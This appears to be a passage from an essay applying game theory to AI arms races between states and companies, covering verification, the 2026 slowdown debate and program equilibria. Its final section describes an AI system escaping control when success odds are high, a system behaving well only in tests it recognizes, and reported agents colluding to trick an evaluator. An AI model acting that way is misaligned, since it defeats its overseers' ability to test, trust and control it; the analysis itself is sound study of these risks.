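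Finding a flaw is close to a best-shot problem, because one finder is enough to warn everybody. Repairing it is closer to a weakest-link problem, because users have to install the fix and an attacker may need only one machine without it. AI could therefore speed up discovery much more than protection.

Varian's analysis of attackers gives a more general test. It compares two ratios: the defender's cost of effort divided by what it stands to lose, and the attacker's cost of effort divided by what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is smaller, the attacker gives up. Otherwise, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. Suppose the defender's ratio is 0.2 and the attacker's is 0.3, so the attacker gives up. If AI then halves the defender's costs but cuts the attacker's to a tenth, the ratios become 0.1 and 0.03, and the attacker returns even though defense has become cheaper.

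Rivalry between states can slow repairs further. A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it, which protects both its own country and its rival, or keep it secret for an operation like Nitro Zeus. Keeping it secret leaves the government's own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds the same flaw.

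## Can rivals see what the other is building, and why?

The same AI model can help a doctor plan a treatment, a bank write software, an engineer repair a network and a hacker break into it. A government that sees a rival building a large data center therefore can't easily tell what the center is for. Jervis's two variables, distinguishability and the offense-defense balance, explain part of this problem. Later theoretical models add uncertainty about a rival's motives and progress.

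### One technology with many uses

Jervis asked whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask instead whether others can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it, which they call integration. The more widely a country uses a technology, the more secrets inspections can expose. The paper applies both questions to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some of the results follow.

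| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements with remote or limited monitoring |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreements |

AI belongs in the bottom right corner, the "dead zone" where Vaynman and Volpe put it in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. AI has more uses than drones or cyber weapons, but the difference is one of degree. States considered limits on both drones and cyber weapons but did not agree on any.

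Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could see the Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space program used the same boosters and sites as the military. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the effort failed. By the 1970s, civilian rockets stood above ground at launch centers while missiles sat in underground silos at isolated ranges, and the two countries could reach agreements. Civilian drones, by contrast, came to look like military ones.

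Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they expect a superintelligence project to be an exception because it would look different from most civilian AI work and no economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed. But a commercial model just short of superintelligence might need much the same data centers and research. In that case, inspectors would have to judge how advanced a project was as well as what kind it was.

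### Whether more AI favors attack or defense

The offense-defense balance of AI is hard to sum up, partly because the term has several meanings. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), it can refer to how likely an attack is, what each side has to spend, or how much damage an attack does. The paper concludes that an overall verdict probably isn't very useful. The balance also differs between fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

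Most accounts treat the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio, so that if three dollars of attack offset one dollar of defense, six dollars offset two. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. In their model of an invasion, a border has ten points an attacker might strike. Suppose each point has room for at most one unit of troops, and each defending unit stops two attacking units. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its army evenly, while the attacker masses its own. If each side has one unit, the attacker strikes a point held by a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. With two units each, the attacker fills two points, and 1.2 units get through. With five units each, half a unit holds every point, and none get through because the attacker can't fit more than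 one unit into a point.

Their model of software is similar. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds x of them at random, and the defender repairs the ones it finds. The attacker can then expect x(1 − x/100) of the flaws it found to remain usable.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching helps the attacker, but it helps the defender once the defender has found nearly all of them. If AI lets everyone search with less effort, attacks could become easier for some years and then harder.

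The second half of this pattern depends on repairs. If defenders repair only 60 percent of the flaws they find, attackers can still use 35 flaws when each side finds 50, and 40 when each side finds all 100. If defenders repair half or less, more searching on both sides never helps them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but AI systems now write a great deal of new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern may hold for defense against drone swarms but probably not for missile defense.

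The speed of attackers and defenders may matter more than the number of attacks. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) presents a model in which a small change in how fast defenders detect intruders, relative to how fast intruders get past defenses, has as much effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks. Nobody knows which side AI will speed up more. Defenders can slow things down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions, and attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

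A temporary advantage for attackers could still do lasting harm. In a model by Trager, Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe, states are worst off when offense has a middling advantage, because they then need very large forces to deter attack. When offense has an extreme advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less damaging. If AI shifts the balance toward offense and back, states may pass through the middling range twice.

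### How a rare aggressor can make everyone arm

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how little doubt it takes to turn a stag hunt into an arms race. In their model, each government pays a cost c if it arms. The cost can be political or moral as well as financial, and only the government itself knows what it is. Arming alone brings a gain g, staying unarmed against an armed rival brings a loss L, and if neither arms both get 0. A government whose cost is below g always arms. Any other government arms if it thinks the chance p that its rival will arm is high enough, which means that

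c < (1 − p)g + pL.

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, L is 20 and g is 0.1. Only 1 percent of governments would always arm. Governments with slightly higher costs also arm because there is a 1 percent chance that they face one of these, which brings the share that arms to 3 percent. Knowing this, others arm too, and the share rises to 7, 15, 31, 62 and finally 100 percent. This all happens in the governments' reasoning, before anybody builds a weapon. Both governments arm, even though there is a 98 percent chance that neither would always arm.

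The fear spreads to every government if, for every c, the share of governments with costs of c or less is at least c/L. It can stop spreading early if low costs are rare. Suppose the share with costs below c is (c/10)² and g is 1, so 1 percent of governments still always arm. The fear then stops spreading at just under 2 percent, because few governments are close to arming.

Talks can stop fear from spreading to everyone, even though aggressors also have reason to sound peaceful. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, governments with the lowest arming costs send a conciliatory message and arm anyway, while those with high costs send the same message and mean it. A middle group, which cares most about matching what its rival does, sends a tough message. If both messages are tough, both sides hold back; if only one is tough, both arm; and if both are conciliatory, only the liars arm. Because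 the middle group identifies itself by sending a tough message, a peaceful government that hears a conciliatory one has only the liars to fear.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that if governments that always arm are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. Their equations give the following results for the example with evenly spread costs.

| Share of governments that always arm | Chance that neither arms, without talks | Chance that neither arms, with talks |
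|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 88% |
| 0.01% | 0% | 96% |

Even if habitual aggressors are only one in a hundred, there is about a one-in-three chance that somebody arms. Hitler, one such aggressor, signed an accord in 1935 limiting the German navy to 35 percent of the size of Britain's, with no intention of complying. By contrast, Baliga and Sjöström think both sides may have been sincere when they signed the 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests.

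For AI, the result means that a non-binding summit could matter a great deal, provided nearly every government prefers mutual restraint to winning alone. If many would race for the prize whatever their rivals do, the game is close to a prisoner's dilemma, and talking does not help.

### Doubt about the technology itself

Governments may trust each other's motives and still be unsure what AI can do. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, study two countries that each have slightly inaccurate evidence about the offense-defense balance. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if offense has the advantage and a stag hunt otherwise. A country whose evidence slightly favors a stag hunt worries that its rival's evidence slightly favors a prisoner's dilemma. A country with somewhat stronger evidence worries that its rival is in the first country's position, and the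 same reasoning extends to countries with even stronger evidence. As a result, neither country ever cooperates, even if both are certain that the game is a stag hunt and that the other is certain too.

In their main examples, this happens when a country needs to be more than 50 percent sure of its rival before holding back. The RAND example with a cost of 3 required 80 percent, so a little doubt about the technology could be enough to end restraint. The stag hunt built from Tan's numbers required only 25 percent, so restraint could survive such doubt.

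Talks are also less useful here. Acharya and Ramsay find that nothing changes if only one country speaks. If both speak but each can choose between only two messages, they prove the same result for games in which each country must be more than seven-eighths sure of the other. They leave open whether richer talks could work. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government has private knowledge of its own costs, whereas here the uncertainty is about the state of the technology, which affects both sides alike. A joint test of AI systems might help more than an exchange of promises, since each government would know exactly what the other had seen.

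### When one side misreads the other

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, study how such doubts develop over time. They define mistrust as doubt about what a rival wants or can do, and misperception as a mistaken view of what it has done. Their model has two countries that take turns to move first. Suppose each gets 1 if both cooperate, 0 if both are aggressive, 0.5 for exploiting the other and −1 for being exploited. Suppose also that each thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is always aggressive, and that a peaceful move looks aggressive 5 percent of the time.

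If the second country misreads the first country's opening move, its estimate that the first is an aggressor jumps from 10 to 69 percent, and it turns aggressive. The first country sees the aggression but doesn't know about the mistake, so its estimate that the second is an aggressor rises to 53 percent, above the 47 percent at which it stops trying to cooperate. From then on both are aggressive in every round, though neither wanted this. The rarer such mistakes are, the more damage each one does, because the country that misreads a move treats it as stronger evidence that the other is an aggressor.

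If both countries can see the mistake, the first understands why its rival has turned aggressive and keeps making peaceful moves until the rival reads one correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two peaceful countries eventually cooperate in this case. In a third version, countries remember only the most recent move, and conflict comes and goes, much as it did in Colombia's repeated civil wars. All three versions assume that countries care only about the current round, so none allows for a government that accepts a loss now to rebuild trust.

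Intelligence agencies seldom tell a rival what they think they have seen, so an AI race in which rivals rely on spying resembles the version in which the conflict never ends. A race in which both sides read the same inspection report would be closer to the version that ends in peace.

### Is it safer to know how far a rival has got?

Information about a rival's progress can calm a race or make it more reckless. Armstrong and colleagues had found that it can raise the danger, but in their model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapt that model to two states and add luck. A state with a given lead in performance, meaning capability minus care, wins with probability

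1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 99 percent if m is 50.

Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners then does more to improve a state's chances of winning. The effect of information also depends on decisiveness. States that learn they are far apart can take more care, since the leader is secure and the other has little hope of catching up, while states that learn they are close take much less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races between bitter rivals whose capabilities could differ widely. A race in which states don't know even their own capabilities is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own.

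They support this with two Cold War cases. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force could not check this and believed it was far behind, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would have slowed this race. In 1957, by contrast, information sped up a race. Sputnik showed the Americans that a close rival had reached orbit first, and they hurried their own satellite program. These cases are good evidence that information changes how hard states race. They are much weaker evidence about safety, since building more missiles or launching a satellite sooner is not the same as taking less care.

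American AI models seem to be only months ahead of Chinese ones. The evidence so far suggests that a small lead does little to determine the outcome of the race, in which case openness about progress should reduce the danger. But if AI began to improve itself quickly, a small lead could become decisive, and the same openness might make both sides more reckless. An agreement to share information could therefore be most useful early on.

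Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which carelessness by either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster. Each state then takes less care, because its own effort does less to keep it safe. If enmity is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, both states' care counts equally and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each takes 55 percent as much care as it would if only the winner's care mattered. This assumes that neither state would take full care in a race where only the winner's care mattered.

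### What inspectors could check

Some parts of an AI project are hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman expect that, with current methods, a superintelligence project would need the largest data centers and identifiable AI chips. Satellite images can show large buildings and their power lines, but not the algorithms or whether the chips inside are training a new model, serving customers or helping researchers design the next system.

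The visible part of AI development could also shrink. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or if better algorithms let them use far fewer chips. If a treaty banned training runs that use 100,000 or more chips, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could do the same work with about 33,000 chips after one year and about 11,000 after two. The limit would have to fall every year, and inspectors would have to check more and more ordinary data centers.

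Inspections don't have to be perfect, at least in a stag hunt. Suppose a government needs to be 80 percent sure that its rival is holding back and starts out 60 percent sure. If inspectors never accuse an innocent country and would catch 62.5 percent of cheats, a clean report raises its confidence to 80 percent. If the government needed to be 95 percent sure, the inspectors would have to catch about 92 percent of cheats.

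The harder problem is that inspectors would learn more than whether a country is complying. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to threaten a country's security. Nuclear inspection largely avoids this problem. Civilian and military nuclear work look alike, so inspectors need close access, but according to Vaynman and Volpe, inspectors who visit an atomic energy program learn little about the country's other forces. An inspector inside an AI data center might learn how the leading model works, what the armed forces use it for and which companies depend on it, and could also learn where a rival should aim sabotage.

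Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers that train the most advanced models away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit one set without seeing the other. A similar separation between space rockets and missiles made agreements easier in the 1970s. They also think governments would accept some loss of secrecy because a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous. That is plausible for military secrets that governments control, but less so for the designs of the best models, which are also worth a great deal of money and which a rival could copy quickly.

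States can also sign a ban without inspections, as they did with biological weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union continued a large secret program, run partly from closed cities that, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, did not appear on most maps. As long as building superintelligence requires a data center that draws as much power as a city, the site will be much harder to hide than a laboratory.

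## Does it matter that companies race as well as states?

Most of the data centers that inspectors would want to visit belong to private companies. Herz and Jervis wrote about states, which seek safety and have no authority above them. A company seeks revenue, which it can earn throughout the race by selling each new model. It needs investors and customers, who may leave if a rival pulls ahead. It is also subject to a government that can order it and all its domestic rivals to slow down together.

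Companies' need for money makes restraint harder. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) notes that each new capability could help justify the next round of funding. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts scientific rivals with commercial ones. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and did much to keep research on new DNA techniques from getting ahead of their understanding of the risks. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. But Boeing had a regulator, so having a government above the companies helps only if it can see what they are doing.

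### When both companies prefer the race

In the RAND example with a cost of 1, each side got 6 if both held back and 5 if both raced, so both would have gained from an enforceable deal. Suppose the players are companies, and a company that races earns an extra 2 by selling better models sooner.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 2.6, 9.4 |
| A races | 9.4, 2.6 | 7, 7 |

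Each company now prefers racing together to holding back together, which makes the game Deadlock. There is no dilemma, because the companies end up racing together as both prefer, and trust, talks and inspections would change nothing. In this model, the game is Deadlock whenever the extra revenue exceeds the harm from the danger. If that harm were 3 instead of 1, the same revenue would only turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

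Deadlock between companies can still be terrible for everyone else. The payoffs include only the companies' own losses, and a company can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does. A government that cared about the rest of the damage could fine companies for racing. In the example, any fine above 4.4 would make holding back the better choice whatever the other company did.

Profit can also favor restraint. Companies that slow down together save on training runs and can sell their existing models for longer. If this were worth 2 to each company, and racing brought no extra revenue, mutual restraint would be worth 8 and racing alone 7.4, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that Amodei's proposals would protect large companies from new competitors. This is a good reason to distrust a slowdown that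 the companies design for themselves, but a slower pace could still make the public safer.

### When regulation helps and when it hurts

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a technology race between two developers to find out when a government should step in. In each round, a careful developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while a careless one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. The developers share each round's income in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A careless developer has a probability r of suffering a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If others discover its carelessness in a round, it also earns nothing for that round. The model averages payoffs over the rounds played, so winning sooner is worth more.

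In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. If the prize is worth 100 for each round of a careful race, two careful developers get 50 each. When a careful developer races a careless one, the careful one gets almost nothing and the careless one gets 100s(1 − r). Two careless developers get half that each. The table uses s = 1.5, the speed advantage in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han.

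| Risk of a setback (r) | Both careful | Careless alone | Both careless | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | Deadlock |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | Stag hunt that requires 82% trust |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | Stag hunt that requires 18% trust |

The game is Deadlock when r is below 1 − 1/s (one third in this case), a prisoner's dilemma when r is between that and 1 − 1/(2s) (two thirds), and a stag hunt when r is higher.

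In Han and colleagues' simulations, developers tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than work this out, and careful behavior prevails only when the risk r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78 percent. They recommend enforcing safety when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, because developers become careful without being forced at higher risks and a safety rule makes them worse off at lower ones. In a short race, this range widens as more developers join, because it becomes more likely that a careless one wins.

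A government can also reduce the speed advantage, s. If a mandatory waiting period cut s from 1.5 to 1.1, the game would be Deadlock only at risks below 9 percent, and careful behavior would win out at risks above 70 percent.

A long race can call for the opposite policy, because the prize is so distant that the income from each round matters most. Suppose each round brings in 4, care costs 1, the risk of a setback is 20 percent, and others discover carelessness half the time. Two careful developers get 1 each, and two careless ones get 1.2 each. If only one is careful, it gets 1.8, because it takes the whole market whenever its rival is caught, and the rival gets 0.96. Each developer therefore does better by being careful, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both took risks. This is a prisoner's dilemma in reverse. Han and colleagues conclude that a government should encourage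 risk-taking in this case.

That conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues find that their results for short races still hold if developers share the damage from each other's setbacks, but they count only the developers' payoffs. In the short race with a 20 percent risk, carelessness raises the two developers' combined payoff by 20. If each setback also harmed the public by more than 50, the expected harm would exceed this gain, and regulation would help. An AI system that could escape control could harm outsiders far more than that.

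AI companies already earn money from every model, as competitors do in a long race. But a company that expects its models to start building much better successors within a year or two will behave as if the race were short. Two companies with the same revenue can therefore respond differently to the same rule if they expect different things.

### A race inside a race

American companies compete with each other while their country competes with China, and each race limits what the players in the other can agree to. Suppose two American companies are in a stag hunt, where each gets a payoff of 6 if both hold back, 5 if it races alone, 3 if both race and 1 if it holds back alone. Now suppose that if both hold back, a Chinese company may overtake them, which would lower each company's payoff by 10. If either keeps racing, the American lead is safe.

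| Chance of being overtaken if both hold back | Payoff from holding back together | Game between the American companies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% | 2 | Deadlock |

Two companies in the same country could trust each other completely and still race because of a third company abroad. Their government has the authority to stop them, but it is racing other states and may not want to.

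How much American companies can slow down depends on whether China would slow down as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. Chinese companies train on the answers of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China.

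Suppose the United States had a 6.5-month lead over China and worked at half speed for a year. If China kept its full speed, the lead would shrink to half a month. If half of China's progress came from following the United States, and that half also fell to half speed, the lead would shrink only to 3.5 months. However, the share that comes from following is hard to measure, and it could fall as Chinese companies develop more methods of their own.

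Competition between companies also limits what governments can promise each other. An American president who agreed to a slowdown with Beijing would have to impose it on several companies, some of which might challenge it in court or lobby the next Congress to repeal it. China would consider that risk before slowing its own AI development. Governments have always needed domestic support for treaties, but the companies have far more control over AI than most interest groups have over a country's missiles.

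### Private arms makers before 1914

Private firms also profited from the arms races before the First World War. Krupp in Germany, Vickers and Armstrong in Britain, and Schneider in France sold more when governments were afraid. The Coventry Ordnance Works wanted naval orders, and from 1906 its managing director, H. H. Mulliner, warned British officials that Krupp was expanding its capacity to make heavy naval guns. In 1909 the British cabinet, divided over whether to build four new battleships or six, eventually approved eight. By 1912 Germany had completed fewer battleships than the British had feared. Mulliner's influence is hard to judge, because the Admiralty had other reports of German preparations.

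Arms makers could cooperate with foreign rivals without slowing the race between their governments. In 1901 armor makers from several countries, including Britain and Germany, pooled their patents in a company called Harvey United Steel, but the British and German navies kept building ships against each other.

Battleship makers depended on government orders, so a government could stop the buildup by no longer ordering ships. AI companies can fund their race with money from private customers and investors. A government that wants to stop them has to forbid a profitable activity, which is politically harder than cutting its own budget.

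### The 2026 debate on slowing down

A company or government's response to a proposal to slow down can suggest which game it is playing. An offer to slow down if others do suggests a stag hunt. Refusing to rely on promises but accepting an enforced deal suggests a prisoner's dilemma played once, and refusing even a perfectly enforced deal suggests Deadlock.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reports that the organizers of a public statement against the company cited this decision in November. The decision is weak evidence of which game the companies are playing, because holding back while a rival races is a mistake in all three games.

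In September 2026, Amodei proposed a three-step slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and governments should require other companies to do the same. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the proposal, and Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well.

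Between American companies, this was a conditional offer, as one would expect in a stag hunt. The offer to China was different, because *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them. China would be slowing down from behind, with less chance of ever catching up. China's commerce ministry condemned the essay, but this doesn't show that China prefers to race, since a government that would have welcomed an equal slowdown could still have rejected this one.

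In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day the essay appeared. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" but added that "we could put guardrails". On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The accord leaves open whether its terms should later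 become law. At the signing, Trump predicted that the race would have a winner and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### What the governments have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI. Afterwards Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

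Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this in a television interview, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Xi called for the two countries to cooperate in keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In an NBC interview described in *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, Trump said both leaders favored at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them.

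None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Two governments can want to avoid an accidental war whether they are in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock, so these agreements don't show which game the US and China are playing.

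Congress could bind the American companies, but it had not done so by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which could be too late if the race is as short as some companies expect. A separate bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. All these bills would apply to the race between American companies and leave the race with China to diplomacy.

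### Words and costly actions

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and asks Congress for a law that would slow development instead. Anthropic also acted alone, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moving more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It now waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research on the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

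The delay is better evidence than the essays because a company that delays may lose ground to its rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead. Google had released four new models since mid-October. One would not expect a company in Deadlock or a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to slow down before its rivals do. The delay could mean that Anthropic thinks caution is worthwhile even if others race, as in some cases of the model by Roussel and colleagues. But better security also protects a valuable product from thieves, and a reputation for caution may attract customers and staff. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and leads others to race too.

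Public statements are weaker evidence because, like the hunters' promises, they may come from a company that intends to race. Investors, regulators and voters are listening as well as rivals. The wording of Amodei's September essay fits all the readings that Alberto describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, which range from marketing before the share sale to a plan that did not go nearly far enough.

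A government, by contrast, may want a deal but refuse at first to get better terms. Trump's refusal to slow down could be a bargaining position, and so could China's objections while it seeks access to American chips. Yet Trump also said that the United States was ahead by at least a year. A country with that long a lead could slow down somewhat without being overtaken, so if Trump believes his own estimate, his refusal suggests a desire to stay far ahead more than a fear of falling behind. That would fit a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock better than a stag hunt. A clearer test would be whether either government rejected an equal slowdown that both could verify, but neither had publicly offered the other such a deal.

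## What changes when AI systems themselves make choices?

Governments and companies can choose how to race, but an AI system, unlike a missile, might also choose how it acts. It may pursue aims that nobody meant to give it, and it may be able to commit itself to a course of action more firmly than any person can. Governments may also ask it for advice in a crisis or let it act for them.

### A weapon with aims of its own

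Rulers have long depended on armed servants who might turn on them. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, as-Salih Ayyub, built a corps of enslaved soldiers, the Mamluks, to secure his rule. A few months after his death they killed his son and took over the country. In October 1918 German sailors refused to fight a last battle their admirals had planned against the British fleet. Allies can be unreliable too. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914, but it stayed out of the war and joined the other side the next year in return for promises of territory.

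Economists study delegation with principal-agent theory. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent whose aims differ from its own and whose actions it can't fully observe. The principal can choose its agents carefully, watch them, reward good results and punish bad ones. Governments have applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in some circumstances, and that delegation can make a threat more believable because an officer might go rogue and fire.

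In the simplest models of an AI race, loss of control is a harm to everyone that occurs with some probability. An agent with its own aims would instead respond to what its makers do. Suppose a system values following orders at 1, a successful escape from control at 4 and a failed one at 0. It will try to escape only if its chance of success is above 25 percent. The same reasoning determines whether a threat of sabotage deters a state. If careful developers hold that chance to 20 percent, the system never tries, so the risk of escape is zero. If hurried developers let it rise to 40 percent, the system tries, and the risk jumps to 40 percent.

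An agent can also hide its aims. Suppose developers think there is a 10 percent chance that a system has dangerous aims, and that such a system would misbehave in 5 percent of tests. After 100 clean tests, the chance falls below 0.1 percent. But if a dangerous system would recognize 98 of the tests and always behave well in those, the same clean record lowers the chance only to about 9 percent.

The two sides' AI systems might even cooperate with each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) cites reports that, in the Hugging Face breach, AI agents worked together to trick the evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Human soldiers did something similar at Christmas in 1914, when British and German troops left their trenches to meet each other, against their commanders' wishes.

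Principal-agent theory covers a disloyal AI system once we add the system as a player. Its usual remedies are less certain to work, because they assume that the principal can still dismiss or punish the agent. That assumption failed long before AI, when the Mamluks' masters lost control of them, but those masters roughly understood what the Mamluks wanted. An AI system's aims come partly from training, and its makers can't reliably tell what those aims are. Many copies of one system might also turn on their makers at once, without having to persuade one another as human mutineers do. A system far more capable than its makers would be harder to control than any army in history.

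AI systems that make their own choices could also become the main rivals. *The polarity problem* examines whether the future would be shaped by one superintelligence or by several that cooperate or fight. Several superintelligences would have no authority above them, which is the condition from which Herz derived the security dilemma. The classical theory might therefore describe relations among them better than it describes the race to build them.

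### Programs that read each other

Promises alone can't produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once. In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets each player submit a program that makes the choice. A program is also a file, so each program can read the other before it acts. In the simplest case, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

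| | B submits the copy program | B submits "always defect" |
|---|---|---|
| A submits the copy program | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A submits "always defect" | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If both players submit the copy program, each program cooperates because the other is identical. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 2 instead of 3, so neither gains by switching alone. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. But the copy program does at least as well as constant defection against either program in the table, so a player can choose it without trusting the other, whereas cooperation in a stag hunt always takes some trust.

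The arrangement breaks easily, and Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, doubts that it would arise in practice. If one player's program contains an extra space, both programs defect even though both players meant to cooperate. The players therefore have to agree on an exact text, though they no longer have to trust each other. Oesterheld proposes a sturdier program. With a small probability, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. The chance of cooperating outright keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that chance is 5 percent, a rival that always defects gets 2.1 on average, still less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that programs of this kind treat opponents that behave the same way identically, even if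 their text differs.

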